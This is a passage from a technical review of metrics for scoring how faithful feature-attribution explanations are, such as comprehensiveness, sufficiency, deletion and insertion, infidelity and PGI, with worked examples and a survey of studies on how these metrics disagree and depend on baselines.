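An attribution has a high correlation if removing sets of words with larger attribution totals lowers the model's score more. Doubling every number in the attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but can make its infidelity much worse. A 44-word sentence has more than seven billion subsets of 11 words, so Bhatt and colleagues compute the correlation over a random sample of subsets, and they warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

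### Disturbing the named features

The second family ignores the exact numbers and tests whether the model's output depends on the features that the explanation picks out. The best-known metric of this kind comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Their comprehensiveness metric, which adapts earlier work by Yu and colleagues, is the fall in the model's probability when the rationale $S$ is deleted from the text:

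$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-S})$$

Higher is better. A negative value means that the model became more confident without its supposed reasons.

Scoring an attribution this way requires turning it into a rationale by taking the top $k$ features. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either setting $k$ to the average length of the rationales that people marked in that dataset, or averaging the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words).

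A comprehensiveness score means little on its own, because some models react strongly to any missing text. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report scores for random rankings. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 and random rankings scored 0.058. On a fact-checking dataset, a ranking based on attention (weights the model uses to combine information from different words) scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random rankings.

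AOPC, or area over the perturbation curve, is an earlier metric from Samek and colleagues, who designed it for images. It removes features in order of claimed importance and averages the fall in the score over the first $L$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-S_k})\big]$$

$S_k$ is the set of $k$ highest-ranked features. In Samek and colleagues' main experiments, each feature was a block of 9 × 9 pixels, which they removed by filling it with random values. The deletion metric removes features in the same way but measures the area *under* the score curve, so lower is better.

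PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds random noise to the top $k$ features and records the average size of the change in the prediction:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

Here $x'$ is the noisy input, and the final score is the area under the curve of this quantity as $k$ varies. Unlike comprehensiveness, PGI treats a rise in the model's output the same as a fall. If an explanation correctly names a feature that was lowering the model's output, removing that feature raises the output, which lowers the explanation's comprehensiveness score but raises its PGI score.

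Some metrics use only the model's final decision. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, describe one that deletes words, starting with those the explanation ranks most important, until the predicted class changes. The smaller the fraction of words deleted, the more faithful the explanation is scored.

### Keeping only the named features

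The third family tests whether the named features are enough. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency metric discards everything else:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{+S})$$

A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues describe sufficiency as a test for false negatives. If keeping only the named features preserves the model's score, the explanation probably left out nothing important. They note that it is often unclear how many features to keep.

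Insertion, the counterpart of deletion, restores features in order of claimed importance and measures the area under the score curve, so higher is better. PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) has the same formula as PGI but adds the noise to the features *outside* the top $k$. The prediction should hardly change, so lower is better.

### Running the deletion metric

Deletion and insertion in their usual form come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Deletion works on an image as follows:

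1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by their attributions.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero.
4. Run the model again and record the probability of the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every pixel is zero.
6. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

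If the ranking is good, the probability collapses early and the area is small. The procedure looks mechanical, but the user has to make several choices before running it:

- Baseline: what replaces a removed feature. Zero is one option. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, a random training example, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence.
- Step size: how many features to remove between runs. The images in the RISE experiments had 224 × 224 pixels, so removing one at a time would take about 50,000 runs per image.
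- Number of features: where to stop. Deletion continues to the end, while AOPC stops after $L$ steps and comprehensiveness may use a single cut-off.
- Score: whether to record probabilities or log-odds.
- Averaging: how much weight each step gets, how many random replacements to try if the baseline is random, and how to combine the results for different inputs.
- Ranking: how to break ties, and whether a large negative attribution counts as important.

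Petsiuk and colleagues did not even use the same baseline for both of their metrics. For insertion, they restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image, because pixels on a blank canvas can create misleading shapes. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. For deletion, they found blurring ineffective, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. (What the baseline does to the scores is a subject for a later section.)

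The RISE paper introduced the deletion and insertion metrics alongside a new explanation method, also called RISE, which came first on both. With a standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.122 for LIME. On insertion, where higher is better, it scored 0.727 against LIME's 0.694. RISE estimates importance by dimming random parts of the image to black, so it may have had an advantage on a deletion test that also turns pixels black.

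Deletion and insertion scores may also partly reflect how concentrated the map is. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion tends to reward sharp maps that concentrate importance in a small area, while insertion tends to reward spread-out maps, which restore useful secondary information sooner. The same paper recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from it.

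### Scoring the two loan explanations

The loan model is simple enough that its explanations can be scored by hand. As before, the gap of 9.5 log-odds consists of 4 from history and utilisation together, 3 from delinquency and 2.5 from inquiries. Removing a factor here means changing it to the reference applicant's value. One-at-a-time removal assigns 4 to history, 4 to utilisation, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. Shapley assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, and the same values as removal to the other two.

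| Explanation | Factors named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, top 1 | History | 4 | 9.5 |
| Shapley, top 1 | Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 |
| Removal, top 2 | History, utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |
| Shapley, top 2 | Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Removal, top 3 | History, utilisation, delinquency | 7 | 2.5 |
| Shapley, top 3 | Delinquency, inquiries, history | 9.5 | 4 |

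(History and utilisation are tied in both attributions. Swapping them doesn't change any of the scores.)

When each explanation names one factor, removal scores higher on comprehensiveness and Shapley scores higher on sufficiency, because history and utilisation interact. Removing the short history loses the full 4 that the pair contributes, but keeping *only* the short history preserves nothing, because it has no effect without utilisation. Delinquency works alone, so removing it loses 3 and keeping only it preserves 3.

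With two named factors, the winner on comprehensiveness changes from removal to Shapley. Removing short history already eliminates its joint effect with high utilisation, so removing high utilisation as well achieves nothing more. The effects of delinquency and inquiries add up to 5.5. Sufficiency still favours Shapley with two named factors but favours removal with three, because the removal list then keeps both factors in the pair and the Shapley list keeps only one.

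A lender with room for only two reasons would therefore choose the Shapley letter under either metric. But the pair with the highest comprehensiveness, 7, is delinquency plus one of the two interacting factors, and neither explanation lists that pair. Both methods rank factors individually, while comprehensiveness scores them as a set.

How the metrics disagree depends on the kind of interaction. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if *either* history or utilisation was bad. Removing the short history would change nothing, so its comprehensiveness would be 0, against 3 for delinquency. Keeping only the short history would preserve the whole penalty, so its sufficiency would be 5.5, against 6.5 for delinquency. An explanation naming delinquency would now score better on comprehensiveness, and one naming history would score better on sufficiency, the reverse of the original result.

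Averaging over several cut-offs hides these reversals, but one still has to choose which cut-offs to include. Over the complete ranking, with one factor removed or restored per step, Shapley scores better than removal on both curves, with a lower area under the deletion curve (3.81 against 4.56) and a higher area under the insertion curve (4.69 against 3.94). If AOPC stops after one step, however, removal scores better, by 2 to 1.5.

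The choice between probability and log-odds can also change which method scores higher. In log-odds, the average comprehensiveness for one and two named factors is 4.25 for the Shapley list and 4 for removal. If the reference applicant's log-odds of default are −7, a probability of about 0.1%, the declined applicant's probability of default is 92%. In probabilities, removal then scores 0.74 and the Shapley list 0.71. The order reverses because the Shapley list's advantage comes with two factors, when the applicant's risk is already low and a further fall in log-odds barely changes the probability.

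A metric based on the bank's decision depends on the threshold for refusal. If the bank declines anyone more than 6 log-odds above the reference, it takes one factor to reverse the refusal when following the removal ranking and two when following the Shapley ranking. With a threshold of 5, it takes three factors with the removal ranking and still two with the Shapley ranking.

### Infidelity depends on how much changes at once

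Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the numbers an explanation assigns to the factors. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose how many factors to name, but still has to choose how many to change at once. The table gives the results for every possible set of each size, weighting each set equally.

| Factors changed together | Infidelity, removal | Infidelity, Shapley | Correlation, removal | Correlation, Shapley |
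|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −0.92 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

When only one factor changes, the removal attribution is exact by construction. The Shapley values are 2 too low for both history and utilisation and exact for the other two factors, so their squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average 2. When all four factors change, the Shapley prediction is exact, but the removal attribution predicts a fall of 13.5 instead of 9.5, a squared error of 16.

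The same interaction produces the rows in between. Removal is wrong by 4 when history and utilisation both change, and Shapley is wrong by 2 when exactly one of them changes. Each is right in all other cases. Of the six possible pairs of factors, one contains both history and utilisation and four contain exactly one of them, so the total squared error is 16 for each attribution. The correlations still differ for pairs because they ignore the scale of the predictions. With all four factors there is only one possible set, so no correlation can be computed.

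Adding a third candidate explanation can increase the disagreement, since each metric may rank a different one first. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four on/off features and compared three attributions of the same output. One was best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Infidelity was measured with single-feature changes, and the other two metrics with two named features. The model is artificial, but switching a feature on never lowers its score.

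Yeh and colleagues show that the choice of input changes largely determines which attribution method has the lowest infidelity. If the changes remove one feature at a time, one-at-a-time removal is optimal. If they always move the whole input to the baseline, any attribution that adds up to the total change in the model's output is optimal. Shapley values are optimal for random subsets of features drawn with weights from Shapley's formula, and the gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny changes to single features.

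Yeh and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since a user can decide which changes matter and then derive the attribution that best predicts their effects. This suits the applicant who may have an error in one entry and so cares about single changes. But a lender that only wants the lowest infidelity score, with no particular change in mind, could get a score of zero for either letter.

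## Do different faithfulness metrics pick the same method?

The loan model is a toy with one awkward interaction. It shows that metrics can rank different explanations first, but not how often this happens with real models. It also doesn't cover the possibility that a single metric gives inconsistent results. A noisy metric may give a different top choice each time someone runs it, and a metric that is sensitive to its settings may do so when someone changes the number of features to remove. More samples reduce noise, and people can agree on settings in advance, but neither helps if two metrics still disagree however carefully people run them.

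Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined one image classifier closely. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics on tabular data. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) covered eight image datasets. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) made the largest set of comparisons, including some on three-dimensional data.

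| Study | Data and models | Explanations | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | 10,000 small photographs, one model | 4 methods and an edge detector | 3 |
| Barr and colleagues | 5 tabular datasets, two models each | 3 methods with 4 baselines each, and random numbers | 3 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 8 image datasets, 256 images from each | 17 methods | 14, mostly for faithfulness |
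| Klein and colleagues | 9 datasets of images, medical scans and 3D shapes, three models each | 17 methods | 20, of which 11 are for faithfulness |

### Noise in a single metric

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychologists can't observe a person's true level of anxiety directly, but they can check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. Consistency isn't enough, since bathroom scales that always add five kilos are consistent too. But a metric that gives inconsistent results can't be a good measure of faithfulness.

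Psychologists check a test's consistency in four ways. Tomsett and colleagues skipped one of them, repeating the test later, because their explanation methods and model give the same result every time. They adapted the other three by treating each image as a rater that scores all the explanation methods.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? | Alpha of 0.04 to 0.48 |
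| Inter-method reliability | Do different methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image? | Average correlations of 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do two metrics give a method its high scores on the same images? | Correlations of −0.22 to 0.77 |

They ran these checks on AOPC, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and on a metric called "faithfulness". That metric changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting fall in the model's score.

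The alpha in the table is Krippendorff's:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the images disagree about the ranking of methods, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, partly because AOPC consistently ranked the edge detector low. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37.

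A low alpha does not necessarily mean that the metric is noisy, because different methods might be better on different images. Isolating the noise requires repeating the same measurement on the same image. Gevaert and colleagues did this 100 times on each of 256 images per dataset for Sensitivity-n, a close relative of faithfulness correlation that removes 100 random sets of pixels. On a large image, 100 sets are a very small sample. When they removed random sets of larger image segments instead, the signal-to-noise ratio rose considerably on large images and slightly on small ones, so some of the noise can be reduced.

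Low alpha matters whatever its cause, because an average over 10,000 images can be very precise and still be a poor guide to which explanation is best for the next image. The same problem affects the loan applicant, who is concerned with only one letter.

### The same metric with different settings

Gradient times input had the best AOPC when Tomsett and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP had the best when they used random colours. Across images, the correlation between the two versions of AOPC ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method.

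Gevaert and colleagues found similar or better agreement. They computed eight metrics on ImageNet pictures with three kinds of replacement: a constant, a blurred copy and random values. Correlations between versions of the same metric ran from 0.54 to 0.92, and the constant and blurred versions never fell below 0.78. They conclude that the versions are largely redundant and recommend choosing one suitable replacement instead of running them all. This is reasonable for most of the metrics, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves plenty of room for the winner to change. (Why the replacement matters so much is a question for the next section.)

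The best-scoring method can also depend on how many features the metric disturbs. Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare integrated gradients with different baselines on a dataset of spam emails. Baselines from the opposite class scored best when PGI disturbed up to 11 features, a baseline of training examples scored best from 12 to 41, and a baseline of median values scored best beyond that. At the cut-off they examined, PGI with Gaussian noise ranked random numbers above the explanation with the median baseline, but the order changed with another kind of disturbance.

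### Disagreement between metrics

Noise and settings can't easily explain some of the largest conflicts. Klein and colleagues combined results from three image datasets and up to three models before ranking the methods, which should remove much of the noise. Occlusion still came second of 17 methods on faithfulness correlation but 15th on deletion. LRP Attention, which builds its map from a model's attention weights, came first on three metrics and 16th or last on three others.

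The "sufficiency" metric that put LRP Attention last tests whether inputs with similar explanation maps receive the same label from the model. It is different from the metric described earlier under that name. Anyone who compares "sufficiency" scores across papers should check which formula each paper used.

The faithfulness metrics agreed only modestly on medical scans and hardly at all on 3D shapes. On scans, when the models were convolutional networks (a common kind of image model), the standard deviation of a method's rank across the 11 metrics averaged 3.1 to 3.4. Ranking the 14 methods at random would give about 4. On 3D shapes, the average was 2.9 to 3.0, and ranking the 11 methods at random would give about 3.

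For image data, Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks. They did in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many baselines) and a SHAP version of the gradient-based method DeepLIFT. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, the ranks did so in only about 27% of cases. These figures cover stability and simplicity metrics as well as faithfulness metrics. A failed test is also weak evidence of disagreement, because a few ranks can look random by chance.

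Tomsett and colleagues got their oddest result when they removed the *least* important pixels first. If an explanation is right, removing these pixels should barely change the model's score. By this standard, the best methods were deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which does not use the model at all. SHAP came third and gradient times input came last. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the usual one with both kinds of replacement pixel.

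Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the edge detector gives low importance to large patches of uniform colour, and painting such a patch in an average colour destroys little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative numbers, so the pixels they ranked least important were those that supposedly counted against the model's answer. The model was more than 99% confident on most images, so removing evidence against its answer couldn't raise the score much. Among the 1,600 images with confidence of 0.8 or less, these methods did better than random removal.

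Across images, SHAP's AOPC scores under the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A higher score is better when the most important pixels are removed first, and a lower score is better when the least important are removed first. So if the correlation is between raw scores, SHAP tends to look best under one order on the images where it looks worst under the other. A likely reason is that, for some images, removing almost any pixels lowers the model's score.

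Some methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, produce maps that highlight whole regions, while others, such as DeepLIFT, pick out single pixels. Gevaert and colleagues found that each group beat the other on some metrics on all three of their large-image datasets. They suspect that the two kinds of map may need different tests, which seems right, because a claim about a region isn't a claim about each pixel in it.

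### Where the metrics agree

Metrics can largely agree that an explanation is bad. On Klein and colleagues' image data, LIME came last or second to last on seven of the 11 faithfulness metrics. This result applies to LIME as they ran it, with a fixed grid of square patches. On 3D shapes, where each point was its own feature, LIME had the best average rank of all 14 methods.

Closely related methods are also easier to compare. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images according to most metrics. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images according to almost all the metrics. Someone choosing between these two methods for either dataset would therefore get a fairly clear answer.

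Researchers disagree more about whether a ranking carries over to new data. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that it often doesn't, while Klein and colleagues find that rankings mostly transfer between datasets and models of the same kind. The two findings may be compatible, because Gevaert and colleagues included tiny images of digits and clothes, and saw fewer differences among their three datasets of large images.

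Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients first because, they say, it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and stability. Their table supports this better for images than for 3D shapes, where Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14.

Agreement between metrics confirms little when the metrics are redundant. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine methods and found that some gave highly correlated results, which they interpreted as a sign of redundancy. In extreme cases, two metrics must agree mathematically. For example, keeping the top 10 of 100 features is the same as removing the other 90. Inserting features from the most important down therefore gives the same score as deleting them from the least important up, if both use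 the same baseline and run to the end.

### The argument that faithfulness is incompletely specified

In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still describe evaluations that use the same benchmarks and reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation accurately represents what the model does with a particular input.
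2. We can judge accuracy only if we know what the explanation claims.
3. An attribution or a rationale doesn't settle what it claims, since people can read either in more than one way.
4. A metric supplies the missing claim. It fixes which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.
5. The bare idea of faithfulness fixes none of these choices.

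So two metrics can reach opposite verdicts even though each correctly tests the claim it reads into the explanation. In symbols, the faithfulness of explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, both score the fall in the model's output and differ only in which comparisons they make. Faithfulness correlation also differs in $\mathcal{A}$, which is a correlation instead of an average.

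They call two metrics $F$ and $F'$ *rank-non-equivalent* if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ of the same output such that

$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful than $e'$. Their proof for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness uses the artificial four-feature model from the previous section. The model's score is 20, and the three attributions receive these results:

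| Attribution to features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Every pair of metrics ranks some pair of attributions in opposite orders. A single reversal is enough to make this true, so it doesn't show how often metrics conflict in practice or why. Two thermometers with slightly different faults would also rank some pair of rooms in opposite orders, even though both measure temperature.

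### Are some metrics just worse?

As with the thermometers, faithfulness may instead be one definite thing that some metrics measure badly. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their formula reproduces each metric exactly, so the metrics must define different quantities rather than estimate the same one with different errors. The exact match doesn't establish this, because a thermometer that reads three degrees high is still a bad thermometer even though it measures "temperature plus three" perfectly.

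They also argue that the eight metrics share one standard of accuracy, because all of them evaluate an explanation using the model's scores. But their framework includes only metrics that do this, and excludes, for example, tests that retrain the model after removing features. Researchers who think a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation might reject the shared standard.

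The loan model is better evidence against the rival view. We know its formula and every score is exact, so more precise measurement would not remove the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. When each explanation named a single factor, the two metrics gave their best scores to different explanations because they change the input in different ways.

Some metrics are also unreliable, as Barr and colleagues showed using a logistic regression. They defined the true attribution to each feature as its weight times its value, then shuffled a growing share of the explanations among the inputs, so that more inputs had the wrong explanation. A good metric's scores should get steadily worse as this happens. Only one of the three metrics they tested did this, a measure of how quickly the model's performance drops as they disturb features in order of importance. PGI scores moved up and down.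 The third metric measures how similar a set of explanations is to the other sets. The researchers acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness, so it will probably give the best score to a poor set if most of the sets are poor.

PGI may have failed the shuffling test because it measures sensitivity, while the researchers wanted contributions. For continuous features, PGI adds noise of the same size whatever the feature's value. In the earlier linear score $2a + b$, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, weight times value ranks $b$ first, but the same amount of noise changes the score twice as much through $a$. PGI therefore favours rankings by weight, and an explanation taken from another input may reflect the weights about as well as the correct one.

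PGI's ranking of random numbers above a real method is harder to excuse, as are Sensitivity-n's noisy scores for large images. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, conclude more bluntly in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Both views are probably right about part of the disagreement, but the size of each part is unknown. Tomsett and colleagues warn that the causes are very hard to separate because the model, the explanation method and the metric together affect the score.

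A more radical response is to give up on faithfulness as a target. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, whose inputs are networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Shanklin and colleagues report that the paper questions whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for such models and recommends choosing a metric's parameters to suit the task.

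If every atom in a molecule affects the model's output, the only rationale that loses nothing is the whole molecule, which would have a perfect sufficiency score but be useless as an explanation. This is a good reason not to maximise a faithfulness score for its own sake. But if a chemist wants to know whether the output depends on one particular group of atoms, a metric that removes that group is a reasonable way to start.

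## What goes wrong when a metric removes part of the input?

Removing part of an input can make it *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data. A molecule without one of its groups of atoms is a different molecule, perhaps one that could not exist. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is also out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. If the model's score falls, the missing part may have contained information that the model was using, or the model may handle out-of-distribution inputs badly.

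Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the photographs, but the original classifier couldn't use it. A sharp fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation found the right pixels, since removing random pixels also causes one.

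Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that, for one trained model, the score fell because someone replaced the features and the model responds to the replacement in this way. They object that this response partly reflects accidents of training, when people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we explain its answers by replacing each word with a special "missing" symbol. The model never saw this symbol while learning the task, so its score for the symbol depends largely on its design and the random numbers it started from. Every explanation compares a word's score with that arbitrary score.

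This seems right, and it explains why the problem matters even to someone who defines faithfulness by behaviour. The model does behave this way on the altered input, but that behaviour may have little to do with how it handles the inputs people care about.

### The baseline can decide the winner

The choice of baseline can also decide which method wins, even when the model treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. For example, the linear model $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ has a score of 7 at the input (4, 1).

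| Way of removing a feature | Fall for $x_1$ | Fall for $x_2$ | Method with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 4 | 3 | Gradient times input (4 and 3) |
| Lower it by one | 1 | 3 | Gradient (1 and 3) |

The deletion metric rates a ranking as better if it lowers the model's score sooner. If removal means setting a feature to zero, removing $x_1$ first gives scores of 7, 3 and 0, while removing $x_2$ first gives 7, 4 and 0, so gradient times input, which ranks $x_1$ first, does better. If removal means lowering a feature by one, removing $x_1$ first gives 7, 6 and 3, while removing $x_2$ first gives 7, 4 and 3, so the gradient, which ranks $x_2$ first, does better. A linear model applies the same formula to every input, so neither result comes from the model behaving differently on unusual inputs.

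More generally, replacing feature $i$ with a baseline value $b_i$ lowers a linear model's score by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The best ranking under deletion orders features from the largest drop to the smallest, so the choice of baseline determines which ranking is best.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) states two propositions of this kind for linear models. The first is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are the best methods under the deletion metric when the baseline is zero. This is correct, although the proof drops a minus sign.

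The second proposition is that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when removal means *adding* random noise between 0 and 1. As written, this is backwards. Such noise averages one half, so in the example it raises the score by 0.5 on average when added to $x_1$ and by 1.5 when added to $x_2$. The gradient's order, $x_2$ first, gives average scores of 7, 8.5 and 9, while the opposite order gives 7, 7.5 and 9. Deletion rewards the lower curve, so the gradient's order does worst. The proposition holds if one subtracts the noise instead, which gives 7, 5.5 and 5 for the gradient's order and 7, 6.5 and 5 for the other. (If the noise averaged zero, every order would tie.)

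The slip doesn't affect the paper's experiments, where the "uniform" baseline *replaces* pixel values with noise. In the linear example, replacing a feature with noise that averages one half would lower the output on average by 3.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, which favours the same order as replacing it with zero. So the second proposition describes a different baseline from the one in the experiments, but the table shows that the general point still holds.

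### Eleven baselines on one classifier

In the main experiment, Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, all for the same classifier, ResNet50. They repeated the ranking with different baselines. There were 11 in all:

- zero, a random colour, the dataset's average colour, its median colour and the image's own average colour
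- uniform noise and Gaussian noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- an image with scrambled frequencies, in two versions

The ranking changed so much from one baseline to another that Picard and colleagues call deletion unreliable for comparing methods. They present the rankings as charts instead of correlations, so their result is hard to compare with that of Gevaert and colleagues, who found three kinds of replacement largely redundant. The results may differ because Picard's 11 baselines are more varied than Gevaert's three replacements. For example, a shuffled image and a black one change a photograph in very different ways.

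Insertion looked much better because, over 14,000 explanations, it ranked the methods in nearly the same order whichever baseline Picard and colleagues used. From this result alone, a practitioner might reasonably conclude that insertion is the metric to trust.

Picard and colleagues argue that the stability comes from a flaw in insertion, which starts from an image containing only the baseline and favors whichever method brings the image back to the training distribution fastest. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the model's internal representation of it with that of the closest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Deletion starts from the real photograph, where the model's score is highest, so most of the area under its curve came from images close to the training data.

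The model's response to an altered image may still be meaningful even when the image is far from the training images, so calling 80% of the score worthless would be too strong. But the result does weaken the case that a stable ranking is accurate, because the scores might reflect the same irrelevant skill under every baseline. The stability also depends on the model. Picard and colleagues found that with a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the insertion ranking changed somewhat with the baseline and the deletion ranking was as unstable as before.

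### Removing information without making a strange image

The obvious response is to look for a better baseline. Picard and colleagues say a baseline should remove the information in the region it covers, and the resulting image should still resemble the images the model was trained on. They measured the first property by how much the model's raw class scores shrank, and the second by the image's distance from the training images. Among existing baselines, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training images.

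An image made only of the baseline should give the model no reason to prefer any class, but many baselines fail this simple test. ResNet50 confidently assigned several such images to particular classes. Even black, which people see as an absence, is just another colour to a classifier. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that a completely black input can produce high confidence.

An image generator could instead fill the gap with something realistic. Picard and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, so the metric removes it, but the generator fills the gap around the dog with more snow. The classifier's score barely changes, and the faithful explanation is rated poorly as a result. In another example, a scattered set of pixels and a structured one led the generator to produce nearly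 the same picture, so both received the same deletion score.

Their own proposal is to build an empty image for each model. A classifier's last layer turns a list of internal numbers, called activations, into class scores. They search for an image that makes all these activations zero:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the part of the model before its last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies into an image. The search adjusts only the alignment $\varphi$ of the frequencies. Their strengths $r$ stay fixed at the average for real photographs, which keeps the image from looking too unnatural. The resulting images differ greatly from one model to another. Picard and colleagues found that this baseline removed more information than existing baselines while keeping images closer to the training data.

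The new baseline is an improvement on the two measures they chose, but they did not test whether it makes the rankings more stable or more accurate, which someone choosing a method needs to know. The argument also has a gap, since deletion and insertion mostly use mixtures of the baseline and the original photograph. A baseline image that is empty as a whole may not be empty when the model sees a patch of it next to part of the photograph.

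Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to cancel the baseline's influence with the symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. According to Picard and colleagues, it made the ranking of six methods more consistent across the baselines in the original test. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 baselines and found that the ranking still depended on the baseline. They suspect that the original test included only baselines that remove little information. The combined score may therefore work among such baselines, but one would already have to know that they are the right ones to use.

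Common practice has hardly changed. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) still follow what they call the standard, in which Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero and start insertion from a blurred image.

### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach and changed the model. Their ROAR test (RemOve And Retrain) works as follows:

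1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% in each image with the average colour, then repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new models from scratch on each altered dataset, five times to average out luck.
4. Compare accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the method.

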